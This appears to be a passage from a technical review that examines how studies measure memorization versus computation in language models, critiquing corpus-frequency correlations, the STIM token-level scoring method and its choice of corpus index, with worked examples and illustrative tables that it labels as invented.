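gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least common 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of the multiplications right, with a gap of 78 points, and 88 percent of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had plenty of chances to learn them.

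This result showed a weakness in an argument based on searching for exact matches. GPT-3's developers had pointed out that equations like those in their arithmetic tests rarely occur in its training data, and concluded that the model probably hadn't memorized the answers. Razeghi and colleagues replied that accuracy can depend on much simpler statistics, such as how common a single number is.

But common numbers also tend to be easier to multiply. The test used about 100 first numbers, so the top tenth contains only about ten, and these are probably mostly small numbers like 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying by 2 is easier than multiplying by 87, even for someone who hasn't memorized the answer. The comparison between 24 and 23 is more convincing because the two numbers are almost the same size. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have ruled out other explanations.

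The type of calculation mattered a lot in another of their tasks. With eight solved examples, GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly and with no gap, since this only requires adding a zero. It converted years to months correctly 45 percent of the time, with a gap of 55 points. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general rule for decades, though they might also have counted the wrong terms.

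Newer models make too few errors in simple arithmetic for such gaps to be large. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gets 99 percent of simple additions right. Even if all its errors involved the rarest tenth of the numbers, the gap would be only 10 points. Frequency can still affect how long a model's reasoning is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1 did better on high-probability examples and used fewer tokens to reason about them. A study of a model that rarely makes mistakes could therefore compare the length of its reasoning instead of its accuracy.

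### From numbers to pairs of phrases

Counting single numbers says little about questions in ordinary language. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, whose final version appeared in 2025, count pairs of phrases instead, one from the question and one from the answer. They call such a pair a task-gram. They compare the counts with the model's probabilities rather than its accuracy, and call the correlation between the two distributional memorization. The method works like this:

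1. Take a set of questions with correct answers. List the n-grams in each question and each answer, and keep the pairs with similar embeddings. For trivia questions, the cosine similarity has to be above 0.75 for three-word phrases and 0.65 for five-word phrases.
2. Use WIMBD to count the documents that contain both phrases, however far apart they are. Drop pairs that never occur together.
3. Divide by the count for the question phrase alone. This gives the corpus probability of the answer phrase a, given the question phrase q: P(a | q) = C(q, a) / C(q).
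4. Give the model the whole question and calculate its probability for the same answer phrase, by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens.
5. Rank all the pairs by corpus probability and again by model probability, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

One of the trivia questions asks which female artist had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". The method leaves out small words such as "I" and "your" and pairs "ever saw face" with "Roberta Flack". Another question describes a tropical plant and asks which food comes from its root, which gives the pair "fleshy root contains" and "tapioca".

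In this table, those two pairs are real, but the other two and all the numbers are invented:

| Question phrase | Answer | Documents with the phrase | Documents with both | Corpus probability | Model probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known red planet | Mars | 30,000 | 27,000 | 0.90 (1st) | 0.60 (2nd) |
| city capital Australia | Canberra | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0.60 (2nd) | 0.70 (1st) |
| ever saw face | Roberta Flack | 1,000 | 150 | 0.15 (3rd) | 0.40 (3rd) |
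| fleshy root contains | tapioca | 50 | 2 | 0.04 (4th) | 0.10 (4th) |

If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Mars and Canberra each differ by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlation uses only the order of the probabilities. In the example, the model is far more confident about Roberta Flack than the corpus counts would suggest, but this doesn't lower the correlation.

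### Strong for trivia, absent for math

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models of different sizes on four tasks. For the question-answering tasks, this table gives the results with three-word phrases:

| Task | Correlation | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | above 0.35 | rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mainly need knowledge | above 0.25 | falls |
| MMLU, subjects that mainly need reasoning | weaker | falls |
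| WMT (translation) | not significant | – |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | not significant | – |

They also tested two sizes of OLMo, which predates OLMo 2, on GSM8K and again found no significant correlation. They conclude that models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for reasoning.

The trivia correlation of 0.35 is the strongest of the four but still modest. The ranking by corpus counts accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in the model's ranking (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The correlations also depend on phrase length. With five-word phrases, the trivia correlation was below 0.25, and the two groups of MMLU subjects had similar correlations.

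*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that a model recalls it correctly, measured at a checkpoint after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The translation result shows why it helps to look at probabilities as well as accuracy, which alone could make it look as if Pythia had memorized translations. Pythia translated better into languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but its probabilities for particular phrases didn't follow their counts, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned general translation skills that carry over between languages.

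For GSM8K, they also measured how often the two rankings put a pair of items in opposite order. This disagreement grew with model size, which they take as evidence that generalization drives the improvement in math. However, a ranking that departs further from the corpus counts isn't necessarily better, since a model could also depart from them by making more unusual mistakes.

### Rewriting the prompt and estimating influence

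Wang and colleagues also tested whether wording that is common in the corpus encourages memorization. They had GPT-4o rewrite the instruction for each task several times, with the aim of making its phrases as common as possible in the pretraining data, or as rare as possible. These are the resulting accuracies in percent:

| Task and wording of the instruction | Pythia 12B | OLMo 7B | OLMo 7B Instruct |
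|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, common wording | 28.7 | 36.4 | 29 |
| TriviaQA, rare wording | 23.2 | 29.8 | 10 |
| GSM8K, common wording | 2.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K, rare wording | 2.8 | 3.1 | 7.9 |

As predicted, common wording helped with trivia and rare wording helped slightly with math. But the math differences are too small to rely on. The test set has a little over 1,000 problems, so Pythia's 0.1-point difference is about one problem and OLMo's 0.6-point difference is fewer than ten.

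The trivia differences are larger but may have another cause. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, so an instruction that led to shorter answers would have raised the score. For OLMo, the common version asked for "a single word or concise phrase", while the rare version asked for "a clear and specific word or brief phrase". With only one instruction of each kind per task and corpus, we can't separate the effect of an instruction's frequency from the effect of details in its wording.

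The other check estimated how much individual documents influenced the model. At several checkpoints, Wang and colleagues calculated which changes to the model's weights would best fit a training document and which would best fit a test answer. The more similar the direction of these changes, the more the document should have helped with the answer. Documents containing both phrases of a pair had more influence than documents containing only the answer phrase, and influence was highest for trivia. This is some evidence that the documents being counted influence the model's answers, although the researchers sampled only 50 documents per question. They ran the check on trivia, MMLU and translation but not on GSM8K, so it provides no evidence about math.

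### Why a missing correlation is not proof of computation

The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did no better. Most of Pythia's written reasoning was therefore wrong and can't show how a capable model solves the problems. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* rules out Pythia for studies of chains of thought for this reason. The paper's scores for single tokens, covered in the next section, support a different view of reasoning.

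The correlation used these models' probabilities for phrases in the benchmark's own solutions, not in the reasoning the models wrote. If a model can't solve a problem at all, its probabilities for the correct steps could be mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate with the corpus counts.

Repeating the comparison with newer models would be much more informative. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo 3 7B scores 75.2 percent on GSM8K. But a repeat would need a new index, because the WIMBD system already had trouble with the 3 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. It would also need newer problems, because GSM8K leaked into Olmo 3's mid-training data.

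The method uses embeddings to choose pairs of phrases, but embeddings handle numbers poorly, as the previous section explained, so it may miss the pairs that matter in a calculation. It also drops any pair whose phrases never occur together in the corpus. If the bakery has 83 trays of 947 rolls, the phrases "83 trays" and "78,601 rolls" probably share no document, so the method would ignore the step that a model is most likely to compute.

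Even with a capable model and good phrases, recall doesn't always produce a correlation. Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to ten unusual problems, each from a single web page. Every solution has the same low count, so the model's probabilities can't correlate with the counts. Leaked benchmark problems could look like this. Because the model would give the memorized solutions high probabilities despite their low counts, adding them to a larger set of problems would lower the correlation.

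### Why a correlation is not proof of recall

Model probabilities can correlate with corpus counts even when the model doesn't recall its answers. People mostly write correct equations, so "7 × 8 = 56" is far more common in the corpus than "7 × 8 = 54". A model that multiplies correctly also gives 56 a higher probability than 54. Its probabilities for right and wrong answers will therefore correlate with the corpus counts, even if it computes every answer.

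Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only correct answers, but the questions still differ in difficulty. The product 7 × 8 is both more common in text and easier to work out than 83 × 947. If a model computes both but sometimes makes mistakes, it should be more confident about the easier one, and this alone produces a correlation between corpus counts and model probabilities.

Facts about the world can cause the same confusion. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often in OLMo 2's pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency, so a model that knows every country's area will usually choose the more common name. To tell whether a model relies on area or name frequency,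 one needs pairs such as France and Brazil, because the corpus mentions France about three times as often but Brazil is about fifteen times as large.

An experiment with artificial data shows that a model can also find frequent text easier to predict without having memorized it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on strings that appeared at different rates. When a string counted as memorized once the model could reproduce it, the most frequent of three strings was memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the least frequent last, after 12. Comparing the model with one that had never seen the string reversed this order. The more frequent a string was, the longer it took for training on it to give the model an advantage, because frequent strings were easier to predict from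 the rest of the data.

Frequency could also improve computation itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines how models represent facts such as a country's largest city. The more often the subject and the answer occurred together in the training data, the better a linear formula described how the model got from one to the other (correlation 0.82). If something similar holds for numbers, GPT-J may have done worse with 23 than with 24 because it represented 23 less well, even if it was computing both products.

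### How models follow corpus counts during training

Fully open models often come with checkpoints, so researchers can see when during training a model's probabilities match corpus counts and when they diverge. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analyzed about 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used infini-gram to calculate how likely each word in a set of sentences was, based on its overall frequency and on the one to four words before it.

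Early in training, the models' predictions mostly followed the frequency of single words. They then most closely matched the statistics of two-word phrases, then three-word phrases, and so on up to five. Larger models' predictions moved further away from the statistics of the shorter phrases. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) describes a similar trend for finished models. The correlation between Pythia's probabilities and five-word statistics from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

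Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the models' probabilities from a word's frequency, its five-word statistics, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At their peak during training, these three measures explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell, most sharply in the largest Pythia models, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below half.

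None of the test sentences were in the training data, so the models couldn't have recalled them. The models' probabilities still followed the corpus statistics closely. A correlation with n-gram counts is therefore normal for a language model, and a study of reasoning should check whether the correlation is higher than for new text of the same kind.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked a similar measure on TriviaQA, the correlation between Pythia's probabilities for the answers and those of the ∞-gram model, which predicts from the longest matching context in the corpus. The correlation rose in the earlier part of training, peaked, and then leveled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in trivia accuracy came after the peak.

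They interpret this as a shift from memorizing short phrases to using longer contexts in a more general way. But the model can't compute who sang "Feel Like Making Love" from the question alone, so its later improvement must depend largely on facts learned from its training data, even though its correlation with the ∞-gram model had stopped rising.

This may be because the ∞-gram model mostly used very short contexts. In 89 percent of cases, the longest match was at most five tokens, too short to connect a whole question with its answer. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On trivia, larger models had a lower correlation with the ∞-gram model but a higher one with pairs of phrases from anywhere in a document. So when a correlation with ∞-gram predictions levels off, the language model may be recalling things that this measure can't detect.

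Chan and colleagues went further by comparing how well frequency and the correct answer predicted a model's choices at each checkpoint. They used three factors to predict which of two countries, films or people the model would choose: how often each name had appeared in training so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. Then they left out one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

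At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the model was choosing familiar names rather than using partial knowledge of the answer. Later, the order of the names in the question often became the best predictor. For country area, the true values predicted the answers best after about 400 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model took about a trillion tokens to reach this point, and the two smaller models never did.

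The same team tested whether frequency causes the early habit by training small models from scratch on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The preference for common names became much weaker, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, although selecting text this way also changes its topics.

The small models trained on ordinary text never completely lost the early habit. Even late in training, after they had learned to compare areas, they were more accurate when the correct country was also the more common one.

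## Scoring every token of a reasoning chain against the corpus

A correlation across a whole task can't show which parts of a particular solution the model recalled. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, by Huihan Li, You Chen and colleagues, compares probabilities with corpus counts separately for each token, using a method called STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization).

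The team argues for scoring tokens because one wrong token can spoil everything after it. In one of their examples, the model had to work out how many animals Rick killed in total. He killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The model wrote that he killed 3 × 3 = 9 wolves today, but the second 3 should have been 12, the number of cougars he killed today, which gives 36 wolves. The rest of its arithmetic is correct (15 − 3 = 12, 9 + 12 = 21, 25 + 21 = 46), but because of that one token its total is 46 instead of 73.

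### Three scores for each token

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. STIM takes the 20 most likely candidates and counts how often each one occurs in a similar context in the corpus. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between the probabilities and the counts. A high correlation means that candidates with higher probabilities also tend to occur more often in those contexts. STIM does this for each of three kinds of context.

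The local score uses the words right before the token:

local(x) = ρ( P(xᵢ | p), f(w xᵢ) )

Here x is the token the model wrote, and p is everything before it, including the question. The context w is the longest run of tokens just before x that occurs in the corpus with x after it, and f(w xᵢ) is how often the candidate xᵢ follows w.

The long-range score uses the question:

long(x) = ρ( P(xᵢ | p), f(Q, xᵢ) )

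Q is the set of five words in the question that most affect the token, and f(Q, xᵢ) is how often the candidate occurs near them in the corpus. STIM finds these words by altering the input and measuring how the model's output changes.

The mid-range score does the same with the model's own earlier output:

mid(x) = ρ( P(xᵢ | p), f(A, xᵢ) )

STIM searches for the shortest stretch of the answer that is enough for the model to produce x without the question. A is the set of the five most influential words in that stretch.

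A token's overall score is the highest of the three, and the team calls the source of that score the dominant source. Scoring a single token can take about 220 corpus searches, with 20 for the local score and 100 for each of the other two.

### The pitanga example

In the team's main example, the model has to count how many times "pitanga" appears in a list made up of two fruits, pitanga and yumberry. The printed list has nine items, six of them pitanga. The model went through ten elements one by one, then wrote that pitanga was "appearing 5 times at positions 1, 2, 5, 7, and 10".

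The token "5" has a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. Its context w is just the word "appearing". The following table shows how such a local score comes about, using five candidates instead of 20 and invented numbers:

| Candidate | Model probability | Count after "appearing" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 (1st) | 900 (1st) |
| 6 | 0.25 (2nd) | 500 (3rd) |
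| 4 | 0.12 (3rd) | 700 (2nd) |
| 7 | 0.05 (4th) | 200 (5th) |
| 10 | 0.01 (5th) | 400 (4th) |

Four candidates differ by one rank, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The STIM team concludes that frequent phrases influenced the model more than actual counting did. But a model that counted and was unsure of the result could produce the same ranking, because it would put 5, 6 and 4 ahead of 10 or 50, and small numbers are also more common in text. The positions the model gave suggest that it had lost track of the list, since items 5 and 7 are yumberries and the printed list has no item 10. Its answer of 5 matches the number of positions it gave, although it wrote the 5 before listing them.

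*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models make mistakes because attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, becomes imprecise when many tokens are similar. This explanation doesn't involve memorization. A formula based on it matched the error rates in several tasks, even some where the researchers had given the model an explicit algorithm. We would expect such errors on a list that repeats the same two fruits.

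The second example has a similar problem. The model had to convert the binary number 10010110 to decimal and wrote 180 instead of 150. STIM attributes this error to the question, because 180 often occurs near some of the question's numbers and symbols in the corpus. But 180 is also the value of 10110100, which differs only in the position of one 1, so misreading the digits would explain the error just as well.

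The counts are also imprecise. Infini-gram's count for "appearing 5" includes "appearing 50 times", although OLMo 2 treats 50 as one token because it uses a vocabulary that OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). Chen and colleagues call their infini-gram frequencies approximate because of such tokenizer mismatches. Infini-gram only estimates counts for pairs that include a very common word, and Wang and colleagues chose WIMBD because these estimates sometimes missed rare pairs.

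### The other 19 candidates

The correlation weights all 20 candidates equally, even though the model writes only one of them and may give the other 19 almost no probability.

Suppose the model writes 33 in the bakery problem, and 33 is the least common of the 20 candidates in the corpus. The other 19 are in the same order in both rankings. Then 33 is 19 ranks apart and each of the others is off by one, so Σd² = 19² + 19 = 380 and

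ρ = 1 − (6 × 380) / (20 × 399) = 0.71

This token gets a high score even though the model chose it against the corpus counts. If the model instead writes the most common of the 20 candidates and the order of the other 19 is random, the score averages only 0.14, although the model may well have picked the token because it is common.

A high score is therefore weak evidence that frequent text led the model to the token it wrote. It mainly shows that the model ranks the alternatives by frequency, which language models tend to do from early in training. When Chan and colleagues retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model from scratch, it already favored common names within the first 1,000 training steps, before the first public checkpoint. A model that has computed an answer could still rank the other, very unlikely candidates by frequency.

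The score is also noisy. If two rankings of 20 items are unrelated, their correlation has a standard error of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The 0.81 in the pitanga example is much too high to be chance, but the difference between 0.24 and 0.03 means little. Taking the highest of three scores also inflates the result. If the three were independent and the corpus counts were unrelated to the model's probabilities, the highest would still average about 0.19, and it would exceed 0.38 about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a single score. The three scores overlap, so the effect is probably smaller.

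The way STIM chooses w also favors the local score. The written token always follows w at least once in the corpus. It is also the model's top candidate, because the team had the model always write its most likely token. If none of the other 19 candidates ever follows w, they tie for last place in the corpus ranking, and with the usual treatment of ties, the local score is automatically 0.38. The other two scores have no such guarantee.

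### Four tasks in normal and long-tail versions

The STIM team tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model on four tasks, each with normal problems and long-tail versions that use rarer numbers, words or formats.

- Applied math uses the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.
- Formula calculation uses only the equations from their solutions.
- Counting uses lists of two fruits. The long-tail lists have more than 20 items or use rarer fruits.
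- Capitalization asks the model to write a book title with the usual capitals. In the long-tail version, it has to capitalize only the last word.

The two math tasks have three long-tail versions. The first multiplies every number by one prime between 10 and 30 and adds another. For example, with 11 and 17, 220 + 23 − 80 became 2437 + 270 − 897, and the bakery's 7 trays of 8 rolls would become 94 trays of 105. The second version divides every number by 100, so the bakery would have 0.07 trays. The third writes the numbers in binary, which gives 111 trays of 1000 rolls.

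This table shows the model's accuracy in percent, with and without written steps. The team left out applied math without steps because accuracy was too low.

| Task | With steps, normal | With steps, long-tail | Without steps, normal | Without steps, long-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied math | 82.0 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Formula calculation | 89.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 | 11.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 | 19.2 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
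| Capitalization | 26.7 | 53.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |

The team interprets the drop from 82.0 to 25.6 percent as a sign that models rely heavily on memorization. But the new problems are also harder, so even a model that computes every step would make more mistakes on them.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes errors of this kind in addition. It assumes that a model has probability p of making an error at each carry of a certain type, independently of the others. The model then gets a sum with n such carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, the chance of a correct sum is 90 percent with two such carries but only 46 percent with 15. This rule matched the errors of some of the models tested. The long-tail results also combine all three versions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from longer numbers and how much from binary or from problems with quantities like 0.07 trays.

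The team also argues that written steps increase reliance on memorized patterns, because the accuracy gap between normal and long-tail problems is wider with them. For formulas, the gap is 50.5 points with steps and 22 points without. But the relative drop is smaller with steps, since the model keeps 44 percent of its normal accuracy on long-tail formulas, compared with 34 percent without. Steps also more than triple its accuracy on these formulas, from 11.3 to 39.3 percent. Counting fits the team's argument better, because both the gap and the relative drop are larger with steps.

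Capitalization gives a more convincing hint of recall. The model capitalized 87.5 percent of ordinary titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7 percent when it worked through them word by word. The team suggests that the model retrieves well-known titles whole, and that the extra steps give it more chances to go wrong.

### How the team chose steps and tokens

For each task and version, the team sampled 200 solutions with a correct final answer and 200 with a wrong one, for a total of 3,200. They scored only one step per solution, chosen using grades between 0 and 1 from VersaPRM, a process reward model (a model trained to grade individual reasoning steps). In wrong solutions, they took the first step graded below 0.9, because later mistakes may just follow from it. In correct solutions, they took the step with the lowest grade. Because the selection rules differ, a difference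 in scores between the two groups could partly reflect where in the solution the steps come from.

GPT-4o then marked which tokens were wrong in each step that VersaPRM had flagged as faulty. It marked no tokens in only 0.5 to 2.5 percent of these steps, which the team takes as evidence that VersaPRM is reliable. However, the prompt stated that the step was wrong and required GPT-4o to choose at least one token, so we would expect few empty answers even if many of the steps were correct.

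### Higher scores on math and on unusual problems

The team reports that overall scores are higher on the two math tasks than on counting and capitalization, and higher on long-tail problems than on normal ones in every task except counting. It also reports that correct steps score higher than faulty ones on normal problems but lower on long-tail ones.

The team repeated the analysis on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model, with applied math and capitalization only, and found the same patterns. These are the average scores:

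| | Normal | Long-tail |
|---|---|---|
| Applied math | 0.430 | 0.482 |
| Capitalization | 0.346 | 0.415 |
| Steps from correct solutions | 0.392 | 0.443 |
| Steps from wrong solutions | 0.356 | 0.468 |

The team interprets this to mean that memorized patterns help on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones the model falls back on patterns that don't fit. That is plausible, and it would explain why correct steps score higher in one column and faulty steps in the other. But the differences between correct and faulty steps are only 0.036 and 0.025. Tokens from the same step aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the few hundred steps than to the number of tokens. Differences this small could easily depend on how the team chose the steps.

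The rise on long-tail problems could also come from the method. An unusual number makes long matching contexts harder to find, so w gets shorter. More of the 20 candidates then follow w somewhere in the corpus, which breaks ties in the ranking and can change the local score even if the model works the same way.

The comparison between tasks is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The team attributes the higher math scores to more complex reasoning, but the tasks also have different kinds of candidates. Many candidates in a math step are numbers, and small numbers are common in text and often correct, while the candidates in a capitalization step may be forms of the same word. A better test would compare easy and hard problems of the same type.

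### What the 67 percent means

According to the paper's abstract, local memorization is often the main driver of errors, "leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens". This figure comes from the following shares, which give the percentage of wrong tokens with each dominant source:

| Task and version | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied math, normal | 67 | 13 | 20 |
| Applied math, long-tail | 47 | 30 | 23 |
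| Formula calculation, normal | 52 | 19 | 30 |
| Formula calculation, long-tail | 44 | 25 | 30 |
| Counting, normal | 52 | 21 | 27 |
| Counting, long-tail | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| Capitalization, normal | 65 | 14 | 21 |
| Capitalization, long-tail | 65 | 19 | 17 |

For 67 percent of the wrong tokens in normal applied math, the local score was the highest of the three. This doesn't mean memorization caused 67 percent of the errors, because every wrong token gets a dominant source, even one with scores of 0.05, 0.02 and −0.10. If all the scores were independent noise, each source would have the highest score about a third of the time. The local score is highest more often than that in every row, but its head start could explain part of the difference.

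The team reports these shares only for wrong tokens. If the local score is also highest for about 67 percent of correct tokens, it has no particular connection with errors. The smaller model's share for normal applied math, also reported only for wrong tokens, was 57 percent.

The drop from 67 to 47 percent on long-tail applied math is more informative, because both figures come from the same method. The team suggests that unfamiliar numbers make the model abandon local patterns and perhaps try a more structured approach. This is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion, that the model relies more on memorization when problems are unusual, unless it relies more on mid-range and long-range patterns in those cases. Higher scores for those patterns could also reflect sensible use of the question and the earlier steps.

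### Finding the wrong token

The team also tested whether the scores can locate an error within a faulty step. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for a token picked at random. The figures were 45.5 and 15.8 percent for applied math, but only 17.2 and 10.0 percent for capitalization. The three highest-scoring tokens included a wrong one in 56.6 percent of steps, compared with 38.4 percent by chance.

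This is clearly better than guessing, but a random token is an easy baseline to beat. One faulty step from the team's material is "Rick killed 11 * 1111 = 12221 wolves today", in a binary version of the hunting problem. Two of its nine tokens, 1111 and 12221, are wrong, so a random guess succeeds 22 percent of the time. Choosing at random among only the three numbers would succeed 67 percent of the time, without using the corpus. Picking the token with the lowest probability would be another useful baseline, since models often assign lower probabilities where they make mistakes. If STIM can't beat these baselines, the corpus counts don't improve the search for errors.

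The separate scores don't support the claim that local patterns are the main problem. Used alone, the local score picks out a wrong token 29.8 percent of the time, the mid-range score 28.8 percent and the long-range score 30.9 percent. The long-range score does slightly better than the local one, even though it is the highest score for far fewer wrong tokens. Knowing which score is highest therefore doesn't seem to help much in finding an error.

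The test also starts from steps already known to be faulty. On normal problems, correct steps have higher scores than faulty ones, so using high scores to flag suspicious steps would tend to flag the correct ones.

### The corpus that STIM searched

Dolma 1.7 is mostly the wrong corpus to search for OLMo 2's pretraining data, but the STIM paper names it as the model's pretraining corpus, and the published code searches it by default. Walsh and colleagues report that OLMo 2's pretraining mix has 3.90 trillion tokens, of which 3.71 trillion are web pages from DCLM. The parts taken from Dolma 1.7, mainly scientific papers, math pages and encyclopedia articles, total about 107 billion tokens, or less than 3 percent of the mix.

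This may not matter much for common phrases, because both corpora contain a lot of ordinary web text. "Appearing 5" is probably more common than "appearing 17" in both, for example. But STIM is supposed to measure what this model learned from its own training data, and the counts are least reliable for the rare numbers and phrases in the long-tail problems.

The gap is most serious for math. An early version of OLMo 2 did poorly on GSM8K, so Ai2 made new mid-training data to fix this. The math part of the mid-training collection has 10.7 billion tokens, including the GSM8K training problems and 6.48 billion tokens from a synthetic dataset, TinyGSM-MIND. Ai2's *OLMo 2* (2024) also lists a reinforcement learning dataset with GSM and MATH in its name. The applied math task uses GSM8K test problems, so the text most likely to have shaped the model's solutions isn't in the index that STIM searched.

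This suggests another explanation for the drop in accuracy. OLMo 2's training data included a large amount of GSM8K-style text with ordinary numbers, so the model may have learned methods that work well for those numbers but poorly for binary ones. The drop would then come from the training data without necessarily involving recall of any solution.

The mistake is easy to correct because the index name is a setting in the code, and infini-gram has a separate index for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model. That index contains 4.61 trillion tokens, compared with 2.60 trillion for Dolma 1.7. Infini-gram's limits on pairs of words would still apply.

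### Two opposite results for GSM8K

Wang and colleagues found no significant distributional memorization on GSM8K, while the STIM team found its highest scores on math taken from the same benchmark. Both studies calculate Spearman correlations between corpus counts and model probabilities, but they rank different items.

Wang and colleagues rank phrases from the correct solutions to many problems, while STIM ranks 20 candidates, most of them wrong, for one position in one solution.

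An invented example with two problems and three candidates for each shows how the results can differ:

| | Correct token | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A, corpus count | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Problem A, model probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Problem B, corpus count | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Problem B, model probability | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Within each problem, the model ranks the candidates exactly as the corpus does, so a score like STIM's is 1. The correct token in A is far more common in the corpus than the one in B, but the model is more confident about the one in B. The correlation between frequency and confidence across the two correct tokens is therefore −1. Both calculations are correct, and a model could easily produce both results.

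The studies also used different models and texts. Wang and colleagues tested much weaker models on the benchmark's own solutions, while the STIM team used a model that solves 82 percent of the problems and scored the steps that model wrote. A claim that a model "memorizes more" on some task is hard to interpret without knowing which of these correlations it is based on.

The two studies thus disagree mostly about what "memorization" means. Neither tests for recalled steps as defined here. STIM's scores more closely reflect the learned associations that Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension. A model can use such associations to rank its candidates and still compute the one it writes.

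### Replications and later work

The team's own analysis of the smaller OLMo 2 model seems to be the only replication so far. Because the two models share a family and training data, it can't show whether the patterns hold for other models. A wrong index would also affect both analyses. A useful replication would search the correct index, report the dominant sources of correct tokens, and compare the scores with those for arithmetic that the model is known to compute.

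*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses distributions that show how often each token followed a given context in the training data. These include tokens that STIM leaves out because the model didn't rank them in its top 20.

Other research raises doubts about assigning each token a single main source. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues studied how models memorize wrong answers in training data for tasks such as four-digit addition. The models still computed intermediate results when they retrieved a memorized wrong answer. If the same happens in ordinary chains of thought, some tokens are partly recalled and partly computed, and a correlation with corpus counts can't separate the two.

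## Experiments that delete training text, change the problem or edit the model

Whether a step is recalled depends on what the model would have written if its training data had been different, which a corpus search can't show. If a model recalls the last line of the bakery solution, it should do worse on that line when the solution is missing from its training data, and it should tend to repeat 111 when the numbers in the problem change. If it computes the line, it would still write it correctly without having trained on the solution, and its answer would change with the numbers.

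Researchers can test such predictions by deleting training text and retraining the model, changing the problem, or editing the model's weights. These experiments give much stronger evidence of recall than a match in the corpus does, but few have been done on single reasoning steps.

### Training with and without a text

The effect of one text on a model has a standard definition, called counterfactual memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) states it as

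mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

Here x is the text, S is a training set that contains it, and S′ is one that doesn't. A is the training procedure, L measures how accurate the trained model is on x, and E is an average over many random training sets and training runs. Both groups of models learn from the same kind of data, so everything they could learn about x from other texts cancels out, as *TRAP* (2026) explains.

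Suppose models trained with the bakery solution get its last line right 96 percent of the time, and models trained without it 94 percent of the time. The difference is 0.02. The line has a verbatim match in the first group's training data, but the match explains almost nothing, because the models can multiply. If the solution also contains an odd remark that the first group repeats 60 percent of the time and the second group never writes, the difference for the remark is 0.6. (All these numbers are invented.)

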